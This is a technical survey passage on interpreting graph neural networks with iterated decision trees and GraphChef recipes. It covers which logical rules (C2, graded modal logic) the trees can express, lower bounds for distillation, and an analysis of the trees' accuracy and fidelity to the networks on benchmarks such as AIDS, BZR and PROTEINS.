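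All trees except those in the last layer use only the neighbourhoods $I$, $A$ and $I+A$. A GNN layer can access only a node and its neighbours, so tests on distant nodes would not correspond to anything the layer computes. Pluska and colleagues report that this restriction made no notable difference to performance and greatly reduced the computation required. It also makes the trees easier to understand, because every intermediate property describes a node's own surroundings.

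The intermediate trees are limited to a depth of two, which is meant to make them easier to interpret. Reaching a leaf takes at most two tests, and the whole tree has at most three, whereas GraphChef's trees can have about 99 each before pruning. A property such as "between 3 and 11 neighbours" fits within the limit, but one with three separate conditions needs another tree or another layer, so the limit may increase the number of trees.

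The last tree has no depth limit. Instead, Pluska and colleagues use minimal cost-complexity pruning, a standard method that minimises

$$R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $R(T)$ is the tree's error on the training data, $|T|$ is its number of leaves and $\alpha$ is the price of a leaf. A branch stays only if it reduces the error enough to pay for its leaves. GraphChef prunes all its trees by their effect on the final predictions, but here the pruning only covers the last tree.

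Using several trees in each layer makes IDTs harder to read than any other design choice does. Each tree can test only a random selection of the columns and adds its own groups of leaves to the list of properties. Pluska and colleagues found that using several trees improves performance on new graphs. A random forest combines its randomised trees by voting, whereas in an IDT the extra trees only supply properties and one final tree makes the decision.

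Ten full trees in a layer, for example, would produce 70 new properties and, across the three local neighbourhoods, 210 new columns of counts. An automatic clean-up then removes every tree and property that the final prediction doesn't depend on, so the reader doesn't see most of them. The smaller IDT gives exactly the same predictions, which GraphChef's "lossless" pruning doesn't guarantee.

The randomness also makes a test harder to interpret. A tree may test the number of neighbours with some property because that number matters, or because the more relevant column was missing from its selection. A reader can't tell which from the finished IDT. Comparing the tests in several IDTs trained with different random selections would give some indication.

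### Using the true labels

In the basic method, the last tree predicts the class that the network gives to each graph, including its mistakes. Pluska and colleagues also test versions that use the true labels:

| Version | Target of the intermediate trees | Target of the last tree |
|---|---|---|
| IDT(GCN) and IDT(GIN) | The network's vectors | The network's class |
| IDT(GCN+True) and IDT(GIN+True) | The network's vectors | The true class |
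| IDT(True) | The true class | The true class |

The two versions marked "+True" use the network to find useful properties but not to determine which class those properties indicate, so the last tree doesn't have to reproduce the network's misclassifications. This makes sense if the IDT will replace the network as a classifier. It is harder to justify if the IDT is meant to explain the network, because the last tree is no longer fitted to agree with the network's predictions.

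IDT(True) uses no network. The intermediate trees still need a target for every node, and the natural choice is the label of the node's graph. The trees then pick out kinds of node that are more common in one class than in the other. This can work when the class depends on how many nodes of a certain kind a graph has. It helps less directly with a property that is useful only after a later layer combines it with others.

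Pluska and colleagues find that IDT(True) is only slightly worse overall than the versions that also use a network, and they suggest that IDTs may be worth using on their own. Because trees grown from the data alone do nearly as well, a readable and accurate IDT distilled from a network is not strong evidence that the network used the same properties.

### What the trees found

The simplest result is for AIDS, a dataset of 2,000 compounds labelled by their activity against HIV. The IDT has two trees. The first has no tests, so its only property is $\top$, which every atom has. The second has the single test $1\top > 12$, which puts compounds with more than 12 atoms in one class and the rest in the other. This rule classifies over 99% of the compounds correctly.

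Pluska and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no existing GNN or explanation method had found this rule. They point out that many explainers work with subgraphs, and that "more than 12 nodes" is hard to express as a subgraph. This is a fair criticism of methods that highlight parts of a molecule, but Pluska and colleagues seem to be mistaken in applying it to GraphChef too. GraphChef's decoder tests how many nodes are in each state, so if the encoder put all atoms in one state, a single test would express the rule. The GraphChef recipe for MUTAG already contains a similar test, for at least twelve atoms in a certain state.

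The AIDS rule describes the data better than the networks, which classify only about 92% of the compounds correctly. A GCN that averages node vectors over the whole graph would have trouble counting atoms, because a large molecule and a small one with the same mix of vectors have the same average.

The rule also shows that a model can score over 99% on AIDS without using bonds or atom types. A thirteenth atom doesn't change whether a compound acts against HIV, so the difference in size probably reflects which compounds the dataset happens to include. A high score on AIDS is therefore weak evidence that a GNN has learned anything about HIV.

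A second published IDT is for BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset in which a program attaches up to three shapes to a random graph: a wheel, a house and a grid. The task is to tell graphs with exactly two shapes from those with none, one or all three. The IDT has two trees in its first layer, with five tests between them, and two tests in its last tree. After simplification, it puts a graph in the two-shape class if both of these conditions hold:

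- More than 31.2% of its nodes have between 3 and 11 neighbours.
- More than 14 of its nodes have at most one neighbour.

In the first condition, one tree separates nodes with exactly three neighbours from those with four to eleven, and the clustering merges the two leaves into one property. The other tree first tests for more than two neighbours and then for more than one. The first test is redundant, because the second is enough to define the property "at most one neighbour".

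This IDT classifies every graph in its test set correctly, but it does not test for wheels, houses or grids. Pluska and colleagues explain that, because of how the dataset was built, the nodes' numbers of neighbours correlate strongly with the class. Shapes add nodes with three or more neighbours, so the first condition probably excludes graphs with too few shapes, and the second may exclude those with all three. As with the synthetic benchmarks that GraphChef solves, the rule is a shortcut that would fail if the same shapes were attached to a different kind of graph. The threshold of 31.2% is also less precise than it looks, since in a graph with 40 nodes it means at least 13 nodes.

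Pluska and colleagues also made three datasets for which they knew the correct rule. Each has 1,000 random graphs with 13 nodes per graph. Any two nodes are connected with probability one half, and each node has attribute q with the same probability.

| Rule | Meaning | Did the IDT recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| $1q > 0.5$ | More than half of the nodes have q | Yes |
| $1\big((A\top < 4) \vee (A\top > 9)\big) > 0$ | At least one node has fewer than 4 or more than 9 neighbours | Yes |
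| $1\big(A(A\top > 6) > 0.5\big) > 0.5$ | For more than half of the nodes, more than half of the neighbours have more than 6 neighbours | No |

For the third rule, the method found a more complex formula that approximates it. The rule has three nested levels, and the trees would have to choose the right threshold at each. The average node in these graphs has six neighbours, so a threshold of 5 or 7 in the first layer would divide the nodes in a similar way and might match the network's vectors just as well. Later trees would then need extra tests to compensate. This probably explains the failure, but Pluska and colleagues don't test it.

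The third rule matters for reading IDTs on real data, because someone who saw only the complex formula would have no way of knowing that a short, exact rule existed. On PROTEINS and on BZR, a dataset of 405 compounds labelled by how strongly they bind to a brain receptor, the IDTs often contain more than ten trees. Pluska and colleagues believe that careful study could extract meaning from these IDTs, but they leave this for future work and say they found meaningful explanations harder to get on datasets other than AIDS and BAMultiShapes.

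GraphChef's recipes for PROTEINS are much shorter than the IDTs, so the IDTs' size is at least partly due to the method. Pluska and colleagues plan to make the IDTs more readable by adding regularisation, a penalty on complexity during fitting. Another option would be to prune all the trees together, as GraphChef does.

### Extensions and later methods

IDTs work on simple undirected graphs. Pluska and colleagues describe how to adapt them to graphs with loops, several edges between the same two nodes, or directed edges. For directed edges, the tests would need separate neighbourhoods for incoming and outgoing edges. Supporting edge labels would require larger changes, and without them the trees can't distinguish a single bond from a double bond in a molecule.

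A later paper, *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026), also extracts rules from trained networks, but starts from individual predictions instead of a layer's vectors. The networks are Simple Graph Convolutions (SGCs), which are GCNs without nonlinear functions between layers. For each node, the method computes a minimal set of node–feature pairs that is enough to preserve the predicted class, meaning that removing any pair would break this guarantee. It then trains decision trees on these sets and extracts rules for the whole dataset.

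This gives the trees cleaner training data, because each set contains only facts that are sufficient for a prediction. IDTs have no such guarantee, since a layer's vectors can differ in ways that never affect the class. Cavalcante and Rocha report compact rules that agree closely with the network. Their results aren't directly comparable with those for IDTs, because they cover only node classification with this simplified network, while Pluska and colleagues evaluate IDTs only on graph classification. Cavalcante and Rocha present their method as an improvement on approaches such as *LogicXGNN* (2025), which builds its rules from subgraphs that may contain redundant details about particular nodes.

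Le and Weber's distillation guarantee doesn't carry over to IDTs because it assumes that every round uses the same small tree. An IDT can have different trees in every layer, so it can imitate networks whose layers do different things, but there is no proof that the fitting procedure will find the right trees even when they exist.

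## Which rules such trees can and cannot express

Pluska and colleagues' method did not recover the third of their invented rules because of a failure in fitting, since an IDT could have expressed the rule exactly. The trees cannot express some other rules, however well they are fitted, because no combination of the available tests is equivalent to those rules. Each tree amounts to a logical formula, so results from logic show which rules the trees cannot express.

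### Logic with two variables

First-order logic describes a graph through statements about its nodes. It can express "x has attribute q" and "there is an edge between x and y", written $E(x,y)$, and it combines such facts with "and", "or", "not", "there is a node" and "for all nodes". C2 is the part of this logic that uses only two variables, with counting quantifiers such as $\exists^{\ge 3}$, "there are at least three". Pluska and colleagues give two examples:

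$$\exists^{=2} y\; E(x,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\, \exists^{=2} y\; E(x,y)$$

The first formula has a free variable, x, and is true of every node with exactly two neighbours, so it classifies nodes. The second has no free variable and is true of a graph if all its nodes have exactly two neighbours, so it classifies graphs.

Grohe's *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) notes that counting quantifiers add nothing to full first-order logic, which can express "at least three neighbours" by naming three different nodes. But that takes more than two variables. C2 gets by with two because a formula can reuse them. The nested rule from earlier sections, "more than one neighbour that does not have exactly one q-neighbour", becomes

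$$\exists^{>1} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \neg \exists^{=1} x\,(E(y,x) \wedge q(x))\big).$$

Inside the second quantifier, x stands for a new node, and the formula can no longer refer to the original one. Such formulas therefore cannot express properties like "x is in a triangle", which relate three nodes at once.

Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that GNNs with a readout can compute every C2 classifier, as Hauke and Wałęga (2026) recount in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C^2*. A readout gives each node a summary of all nodes in the graph, in addition to the messages from its neighbours. Without a readout, the first-order node properties that GNNs can compute are exactly those of graded modal logic, a smaller logic in which every quantifier counts neighbours of the current node. It can express "at least three neighbours with q" but not "at least three non-neighbours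 with q".

### From formulas to trees

Pluska and colleagues prove that IDTs can express every C2 formula with one free variable. Barceló and colleagues had already shown that each such formula is equivalent to a combination of the tests $S\varphi > n$ from the previous section, so the proof only has to turn these combinations into trees.

*The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) contains a formula that makes a good example. It is true of a node if two conditions hold. The node has at most two neighbours with p, and the graph contains at least three nodes with p that each have at least three non-neighbours with p (counting the node itself as a non-neighbour). In the notation for IDTs this is

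$$\neg(Ap > 2)\ \wedge\ 1\big(p \wedge ((1-A)p > 2)\big) > 2.$$

The tests are nested two deep, so the IDT needs two layers:

1. The tree in the first layer applies the tests $Ap > 2$, $Ip > 0$ and $(1-A)p > 2$ on every path. It has eight leaves, one for each combination of answers.
2. Four of these leaves together mean "at most two neighbours with p". Call this property $\alpha$. Two leaves together mean "has p, and has at least three non-neighbours with p". Call this property $\beta$.
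3. The tree in the second layer tests $I\alpha > 0$ and $1\beta > 2$. The leaf where both are true is the rule.

The same steps work for any formula, with one more layer for each additional level of nesting. A full tree has a leaf for every combination of answers to its tests, so any combination of those tests using "and", "or" and "not" corresponds to a set of leaves. Tests of the form $I\varphi > 0$ carry earlier results forward to the layer that uses them.

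Conversely, any IDT with count tests can be turned into a C2 formula by replacing each property, layer by layer, with the tests on the paths to its leaves.

The proof uses large trees. A full tree over ten tests has 1,024 leaves, while the intermediate trees that Pluska and colleagues fit have at most four leaves. The theorem therefore describes what IDTs can express when their size is unlimited. A fitted IDT may need extra trees or layers to express the same rule, and it may not be able to express it at all.

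### Shares and comparisons

Tests on shares can express rules that no first-order formula can. Pluska and colleagues prove this with a zero-one law, by which the probability that any given first-order statement is true of a random graph tends to either 0 or 1 as the number of nodes grows. For example, if each node has attribute p with probability one half, the probability that at least five nodes have p tends to 1, and the probability that all nodes have p tends to 0. But the probability that more than half of the nodes have p tends to one half. It is about 0.38 for 10 nodes, 0.46 for 100 and 0.496 for 10,000. No first-order formula is therefore equivalent to the test $1p > 0.5$.

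The printed proof has $Ip > 0.5$ instead, which must be a misprint. The symbol $I$ stands for the node itself, so the share is either 0 or 1 and the test only checks whether the node has $p$, which is a first-order property. An example shortly before the proof has the correct formula.

Even with shares, IDTs cannot express "more red than blue neighbours". Pluska and colleagues state this without a proof, but two star-shaped graphs show why. Each has a white node at the centre with 10,000 neighbours, which have no other edges:

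| | Red neighbours | Blue neighbours | White neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First star | 1,255 | 1,254 | 7,491 |
| Second star | 1,254 | 1,255 | 7,491 |

An IDT whose count thresholds go up to 1,000 and whose share thresholds are whole percentages gives the centres of both stars the same answer, although only the first centre has more red neighbours than blue. Both centres have more than 1,000 neighbours of each of these colours, and the red and blue shares all lie between 12% and 13%. Combining colours doesn't help, because "red or white" covers 87.46% of the neighbours in one star and 87.45% in the other, so no whole-percentage threshold separates them. Nesting doesn't help either, since outer nodes of the same colour all pass the same tests. An IDT with higher or finer thresholds would fail on larger stars.

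A GNN can compute in one layer whether a node has more red neighbours than blue ones. If the features are one-hot codes for the colours, the sum over neighbours contains the number of red neighbours $r$ and the number of blue neighbours $b$. One unit of the perceptron can then compute $\max(0, r-b)$, which is positive exactly when $r > b$. GraphChef's comparison feature tests this directly, so Müller and colleagues avoid a series of count tests.

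GraphChef has no direct test for the share of a node's neighbours that are in a given state. It can express "more than half of the neighbours are red" if an earlier layer puts all red nodes in one state and all others in another, because it then only has to compare the two counts. It can't express "more than one third of the neighbours are red" this way. For example, take two star graphs, one whose centre has 3,400 red and 6,600 white neighbours and one whose centre has 3,300 red and 6,700 white. Only the first centre meets the one-third rule, but white is ahead in both stars and all four counts are above 3,000. A recipe with thresholds up to 3,000 therefore cannot distinguish the two centres, however many states it has.

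GraphChef also can't count a node's non-neighbours, and it counts over the whole graph only in the decoder for graph classification, so a recipe that classifies nodes can't use the size of the graph. Since each node has only one state, a recipe may need $2^h$ states to record $h$ independent facts about a node, and ten states are enough for only three. An IDT would need only $h$ properties to record the same $h$ facts.

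| Test | Example | Logic it requires | IDT | GraphChef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of neighbours | At least three neighbours with q | Graded modal logic | Yes | Yes |
| Count of all nodes | At least three nodes with q in the graph | C2 | Yes | Only when classifying graphs |
| Count of non-neighbours | At least three non-neighbours with q | C2 | Yes, in the general form | No |
| Share | More than one third of neighbours are red | Beyond first-order logic | Yes | No, except for one half |
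| Comparison | More red than blue neighbours | Beyond first-order logic with shares | No | Yes |

Neither GraphChef nor IDTs are more expressive overall. GraphChef suits datasets where the class depends on a comparison, such as Negative Evidence, and IDTs suit those where it depends on a percentage.

### First-order rules outside C2

Hauke and Wałęga have shown that GNNs can compute at least one first-order rule that C2 cannot express. Barceló and colleagues asked in 2020 whether such rules exist, and Pluska and colleagues still called the question open in 2024. Shares and comparisons don't settle it because they lie outside first-order logic.

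The counterexample is a strict linear order, a directed graph whose nodes can be ranked so that each has an edge to every higher-ranked node and to no others. First-order logic can define these graphs, but the definition includes the condition that edges from x to y and from y to z imply an edge from x to z, which takes three variables.

A GNN can recognise a strict linear order without checking this condition. It is enough that no node has an edge to itself, that every two nodes have an edge between them, and that no two nodes have the same number of incoming edges. The first layer in Hauke and Wałęga's network gives a node with $n$ incoming edges the number $10^n$. The second layer adds up the numbers of the nodes from which those edges come. For four nodes in a strict linear order, the results are:

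| Rank | Incoming edges | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,000 | 111 |

A readout then checks that all the first-layer numbers differ and that each node with $n$ incoming edges has a second-layer number made of $n$ ones.

No C2 formula can do the same, because every formula has a maximum count and a maximum nesting depth. For formulas of depth two that count up to two, Hauke and Wałęga take an order of 11 nodes and a copy in which the edge from the fifth node to the seventh is reversed. The copy is not an order, since the fifth, sixth and seventh nodes now form a cycle. But these nodes all have more than two nodes before and after them, so no such formula can distinguish the copy from the order. The same argument works for deeper formulas and higher counts, using longer orders.

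The original question was about undirected graphs. Hauke and Wałęga cover these by replacing each directed edge with a path of three undirected edges. The colours of the path's two inner nodes show the direction.

*Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that plain sums are enough, so the example does not depend on powers of ten, which are unusual for a network to compute. The paper proves that a graph with $n$ nodes is a strict linear order if and only if it has $\binom{n}{2}$ edges and $\binom{n}{3}$ routes that follow two edges in a row. With three nodes, for example, an order has one such route and a cycle has three. A six-layer network can compute and check both numbers.

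Funk and Kojelis also find conditions under which the gap disappears. If each node has at most a fixed number of neighbours, as in molecules, the first-order node properties that GNNs with a readout can compute are exactly those expressible in graded modal logic with added counts over the whole graph, all of which are in C2.

This also supports Pluska and colleagues' decision to allow only local neighbourhoods before the last tree. A count over the whole graph has the same result at every node, so the IDT can compute it in the last tree. For molecules, whose atoms have a limited number of neighbours, this restricted form can therefore express every first-order rule about whole graphs that a GNN can compute, if the trees are large enough. The guarantee doesn't cover Reddit threads, which have no such limit.

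### Two triangles and a six-node cycle

There are some rules that neither the trees nor the network can express. Suppose one graph is two separate triangles, another is a single ring of six nodes, and the nodes have no features. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours and starts with the same vector, so in each layer the sum over neighbours is the same for every node, and so is the new vector. Pooling then adds up six identical vectors for each graph, so a GIN gives both graphs the same class whatever its weights.

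GraphChef's recipe for MUTAG ignores atom types, so it can run on these graphs. As molecules, the graphs would be two cyclopropanes and one cyclohexane, with the hydrogen atoms left out.

| Layer | What holds for every node in both graphs | New state |
|---|---|---|
| First | It has two neighbours | 3 |
| Second | It has more neighbours in state 3 than in state 1 | 5 |
| Third | It has a neighbour in state 5 | 3 |
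| Fourth | It is in state 3 and has two neighbours in state 3 | 1 |

Each graph has six nodes in state 3 after the third layer, where the decoder requires twelve, and none in state 5 after the fourth, where it requires eight, so the recipe classifies both as not mutagenic. Other thresholds could change the class, but both graphs would still get the same one.

The Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, from the 1960s, shows which graphs GNNs cannot distinguish. It starts with the nodes' features as colours and repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. Hauke and Wałęga recount that some GNN can distinguish two graphs exactly when this algorithm can, and that C2 has the same power to distinguish graphs. Adding tests on shares and comparisons doesn't help to distinguish the remaining graphs, because these tests only use counts that are identical in both graphs.

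The same problem can occur with connected graphs. Decalin consists of two six-carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. Each has ten carbon atoms, and the algorithm assigns the same colours to both molecules.

Without suitable node features, neither a GIN nor a recipe can test whether three nodes form a triangle, such as the roof of the house in BA-2Motifs. A network may therefore rely on a shortcut because it cannot express the intended rule. An explanation that attributes a general triangle test to a GIN without such features must be wrong, even if it highlights a triangle in every example.

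Node features can let such trees distinguish graphs that they otherwise could not, such as a pair of triangles and a six-node ring. If one node in each graph has attribute q, the rule "has a neighbour with q, and has a neighbour that itself has a neighbour with q" is true of two nodes in the pair of triangles and of none in the ring.

### One tree per layer or one flat tree

Replacing the whole sequence of trees with a single flat tree, as Aytekin's exact conversion would, can require exponentially many leaves. Le and Weber prove that every flat tree needs this many leaves to decide whether a path of at most two edges connects two given nodes (here numbered 1 and $n$).

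Their proof counts leaves. It considers only graphs in which every edge involves node 1 or node $n$. A tree can't safely answer "no" until it has found that the direct edge is missing and that, for each of the other $n-2$ nodes, at least one of the two edges needed for a path is missing. Every "no" leaf therefore fixes at least $n-1$ edges, so it covers at most $2^{-(n-1)}$ of these graphs. But the right answer is "no" for a share of $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{n-2}$ of them, so the number of leaves must be at least

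$$\frac{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{n-2}}{2^{-(n-1)}} = \left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^{n-2}.$$

This is 26 leaves for 10 nodes, about 280 million for 50 and about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ for 100.

An IDT needs one test per round to check whether a path of at most two edges connects node 1 to node $n$. Only node 1 starts with attribute m. In each round, the test $(I+A)m > 0$ gives the attribute to every node that has it or has a neighbour with it. After two rounds, node $n$ has the attribute exactly if such a path exists. The same test works for graphs of any size.

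The lower bound applies to flat trees that test one edge at a time. A flat tree could answer the question with two tests if one column recorded the direct edge and another recorded the number of common neighbours. But whoever chose the columns would have to know in advance that common neighbours matter, whereas message passing can compute such quantities from simpler ones.

Le and Weber's guarantee for distilling a network into repeated trees rests on these assumptions:

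- The network computes a rule that consists of a small decision tree applied for a fixed number of rounds, with one bit of information per node.
- The nodes have numbers, and the tree can treat each numbered node differently.
- For every path from the root of the true tree, complete or not, a weighted sum of the network's internal values gives the result of repeating that path alone as the rule. The weights must also be small.

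Under these assumptions, the algorithm will, with high probability, find a repeated tree that agrees with the network on nearly all inputs. It builds candidate paths one test at a time and keeps those whose results it can read from the network's internal values. It then assembles the remaining paths into the tree that best matches the network's predictions.

The running time depends on $2^{nrl}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $r$ the depth of the tree and $l$ the number of rounds. With six nodes, six rounds and trees of depth three, as in one of Le and Weber's experiments, this is already $2^{108}$. They therefore tested a faster approximation, with an ordinary residual network as the source instead of a GNN:

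| Depth of the true trees | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the distilled trees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 74–76% |
| 3 | 100% | 90–91% |
| 4 | 88% | 63–68% |
| 5 | 79% | 66–69% |

The distilled trees perform much worse than the network at every depth, even where the network is perfect, so these experiments don't show that the method works well in practice. GraphChef and IDTs make the problem easier by applying the same trees to every node. Le and Weber suggest that sharing trees this way could reduce the resources needed for larger graphs, but they have not proved it.

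## How closely the trees match the network

An iterated decision tree (IDT) of unlimited size can express any C2 rule, but the trees people fit in practice are small and may match a network closely or poorly. Müller and colleagues measured accuracy but not fidelity for GraphChef. Pluska and colleagues measured both for IDTs.

### GraphChef's accuracy

Müller and colleagues trained each model on ten different splits of each dataset and averaged the test accuracy. As baselines they used two kinds of ordinary decision tree without message passing. For graph classification, the plain tree receives the number of nodes of each type. The other version also receives the number of nodes with each degree, meaning each number of neighbours. All figures are percentages:

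| Dataset | Plain tree | Tree with degrees | GIN | Dish network | Recipe, unpruned | Recipe, lossless pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 43 | 43 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative Evidence | 51 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BA-Shapes | 43 | 86 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Tree-Cycles | 59 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Tree-Grid | 58 | 76 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| BA-2Motifs | 50 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
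| MUTAG | 83 | 85 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 85 |
| Mutagenicity | 71 | 72 | 81 | 79 | 75 | 74 |
| BBBP | 83 | 83 | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| PROTEINS | 74 | 71 | 70 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 57 | 71 | 69 | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 75 | 80 | 87 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| COLLAB | 59 | 70 | 72 | 70 | 69 | 69 |

The recipes do very well on the six synthetic datasets. Infection and Negative Evidence are the most convincing cases because node degrees don't help there. A node's class depends on which nodes are nearby, and a tree without message passing is right about half the time or less. The recipe is right every time, so it must be passing the relevant information along the edges.

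The real-world datasets are much weaker evidence. A plain tree that only counts node types is at least as accurate as GIN on PROTEINS and BBBP, and so is the tree with degrees on IMDB-BINARY. Since simple counts do this well, a recipe that matches GIN's accuracy on these three datasets gives little evidence that it captures message passing. COLLAB is similar, since the recipe is one point below the tree with degrees. On MUTAG, GIN leads that tree by three points, but the lead could easily be chance because there are only 188 compounds and the standard deviations are 5 to 7 points.

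Averaged over the seven real-world datasets, GIN scores 78.3%, the unpruned recipe scores 77.4%, and the tree that uses only node types and degrees scores 76.0%. Nearly all of GIN's 2.3-point advantage over that tree comes from Mutagenicity and REDDIT-BINARY.

On REDDIT-BINARY, the recipe scores 88%, eight points more than the tree with degrees and one more than GIN. GIN's average may understate what it can do, because its standard deviation is 10 points, compared with 3 for the recipe. For example, nine runs at 90% and one failed run at 58% would produce about the same average and spread. In that case, the recipe would still be only two points below GIN's successful runs.

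The recipe does less well on Mutagenicity. The tree with degrees scores 72% and GIN 81%, so message passing adds nine points. The recipe scores 75%, which recovers a third of that gap. The dish network recovers seven of the nine points, so restricting nodes to discrete states lowers accuracy by two points and replacing the perceptrons with trees lowers it by another four. Lossless pruning lowers it by one more. Müller and colleagues conclude that their simplifications don't reduce accuracy, which is a fair summary of most of the table but not of Mutagenicity, the real-world dataset on which GIN has the largest lead over the simple trees.

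### What accuracy implies about fidelity

Two models with similar accuracy can be right on different graphs, as with the ten invented proteins in the first section. Suppose the dish network is right on 79 of 100 test compounds from Mutagenicity and the recipe is right on 75. They agree most if the network is also right on all 75 of those compounds, in which case they differ on four and agree on 96. They agree least if they never make a mistake on the same compound. The network's 21 errors and the recipe's 25 are then all disagreements, 46 in total, and they agree on the other 54.

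In general, if the network has accuracy $a$, the recipe has accuracy $b$, and $a + b$ is at least 1, the fidelity $F$ satisfies

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; F \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

These limits also hold for averages over several runs. For the unpruned recipes and the dish networks from which they come, the published accuracies allow the following:

| Dataset | Lowest possible fidelity | Highest possible fidelity |
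|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 76% | 100% |
| Mutagenicity | 54% | 96% |
| BBBP | 65% | 99% |
| PROTEINS | 42% | 100% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 39% | 99% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 78% | 98% |
| COLLAB | 39% | 99% |

The true fidelity is probably in the upper part of each range, because every tree was trained to reproduce the network's states. If the recipe and the network made their mistakes independently on Mutagenicity, they would agree on about 65% of compounds, and trees copied from the network probably agree with it more often than that. But pruning by true labels and errors that build up between trees both tend to lower fidelity, and we can't tell from accuracy by how much. Running the test graphs through both models and counting the matching predictions would be enough to measure it.

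The range of possible agreement is narrow when both models are nearly perfect. On the synthetic datasets, the dish network and the recipe each score at least 99%, so they agree on at least about 98% of cases. GraphChef's recipes therefore match their networks closely on these datasets, at least on graphs like those in the tests.

### The fidelity of iterated decision trees

Pluska and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, with the same splits for all models. They tested IDTs on AIDS, BZR, PROTEINS, BAMultiShapes and the three invented rules from the section on distillation. In the tables below, the "share rule" is that more than half of the nodes have q, the "degree rule" is that some node has fewer than 4 or more than 9 neighbours, and the "three-level rule" is the one that the method failed to recover. Here are the accuracies in percent:

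| Dataset | GCN | GIN | IDT(GCN) | IDT(GCN+True) | IDT(GIN) | IDT(GIN+True) | IDT(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 92 | 92 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| BZR | 81 | 80 | 79 | 83 | 80 | 83 | 81 |
| PROTEINS | 72 | 73 | 73 | 74 | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| Share rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Degree rule | 88 | 88 | 93 | 97 | 92 | 95 | 96 |
| Three-level rule | 81 | 82 | 94 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 99 |
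| BAMultiShapes | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The IDTs are at least as accurate as the networks in almost every case. Pluska and colleagues say that IDT(GCN+True), which takes its properties from the GCN but learns the final class from the true labels, is consistently the most accurate. But on the three-level rule, IDT(True), which uses no network, scores 99%, while IDT(GCN+True) scores 96%.

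Pluska and colleagues report that they recovered the degree rule exactly, but most of the trees distilled from the GCN alone can't have been equivalent to it. An equivalent IDT would score 100%, and IDT(GCN) averages 93% with a standard deviation of 2 points. IDT(GCN+True) averages 97% with a standard deviation of 7 points, which is consistent with several perfect runs and one or two poor ones.

On BZR, IDT(GCN+True) is more accurate than the GCN (83% compared with 81%) but has a lower macro F1 score (63% compared with 73%). Pluska and colleagues report this second measure, which scores a model on each class separately and averages the results, because accuracy can be high even when a model neglects the smaller class. For example, if 80% of graphs belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is 80% accurate but has a macro F1 score of only 44%. IDT(GCN+True) probably predicts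 the larger class in BZR too often.

For fidelity, Pluska and colleagues counted how often each model agrees with the GCN:

| Dataset | IDT(GCN) | IDT(True) | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| BZR | 80% | 79% | 90% |
| PROTEINS | 84% | 80% | 90% |
| Share rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Degree rule | 92% | 85% | 94% |
| Three-level rule | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| BAMultiShapes | 99% | 98% | 97% |

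On PROTEINS, the distilled tree has a fidelity of 84%, but IDT(True), which learned from the true labels without access to the GCN, also agrees with the GCN on 80% of proteins. Two models that learn from the same labels will both get the easy cases right and will often make the same mistakes on misleading ones. If IDT(True) and the GCN made their errors independently, their accuracies imply that they would agree on only about 60% of proteins. So only the four-point difference between 80% and 84% can count as evidence that distillation transferred something specific to the GCN.

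The GIN is another baseline. Pluska and colleagues trained it separately, so it doesn't explain the GCN in any useful sense, yet it agrees with the GCN on 90% of proteins. A tree that described this GCN well should agree with it more often than that. Given these baselines, the tree's 84% agreement doesn't prove that it captured how the network works.

On BZR the distilled tree is only one point above IDT(True) and ten points below the GIN. Distillation helps most on the degree rule, where it adds seven points. Averaged over the seven datasets, the gain is about two points.

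The results for trees distilled from the GIN are similar. On PROTEINS, such a tree agrees with the GIN on 87% of graphs, compared with 80% for IDT(True) and 90% for the GCN. This is the best result for distillation on a real dataset. On BZR, the figures are 80%, 77% and 90%. On the three-level rule, both kinds of tree agree with the GIN on 82% of graphs, so using the network did not improve fidelity.

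For unbalanced datasets, another useful baseline would be a model that gives every graph the network's most common class. If the network puts 80% of graphs in one class, this baseline has a fidelity of 80%. The macro F1 scores on BZR suggest that favoring the most common class may account for part of the trees' fidelity there.

### Do the trees repeat the network's mistakes?

Pluska and colleagues note that the two networks usually agree more with each other than with the trees, and suggest that IDTs work in a fundamentally different way. But a tree that is more accurate than a network has to disagree with it on some graphs. On the three-level rule, the tree's accuracy of 94% and the network's 81% limit fidelity to 87%, and the actual figure is 83%. On AIDS, the limit is 93% and the actual figure is 92%. In these cases, fidelity is low mostly because the tree is right where the network is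 wrong.

BZR and PROTEINS support this suggestion better. On both datasets, the tree and the GCN are about equally accurate, so fidelity could have reached 98% or 99%. Instead, they disagree on 20% of the compounds and 16% of the proteins, and each is right in roughly half of these cases.

The published figures also show how many of the network's mistakes a tree repeats. All these datasets have two classes, so whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Adding up the two error rates therefore counts each shared mistake twice and each disagreement once, and the share of graphs that both models get wrong is

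$$\frac{(1-a) + (1-b) - (1-F)}{2}.$$

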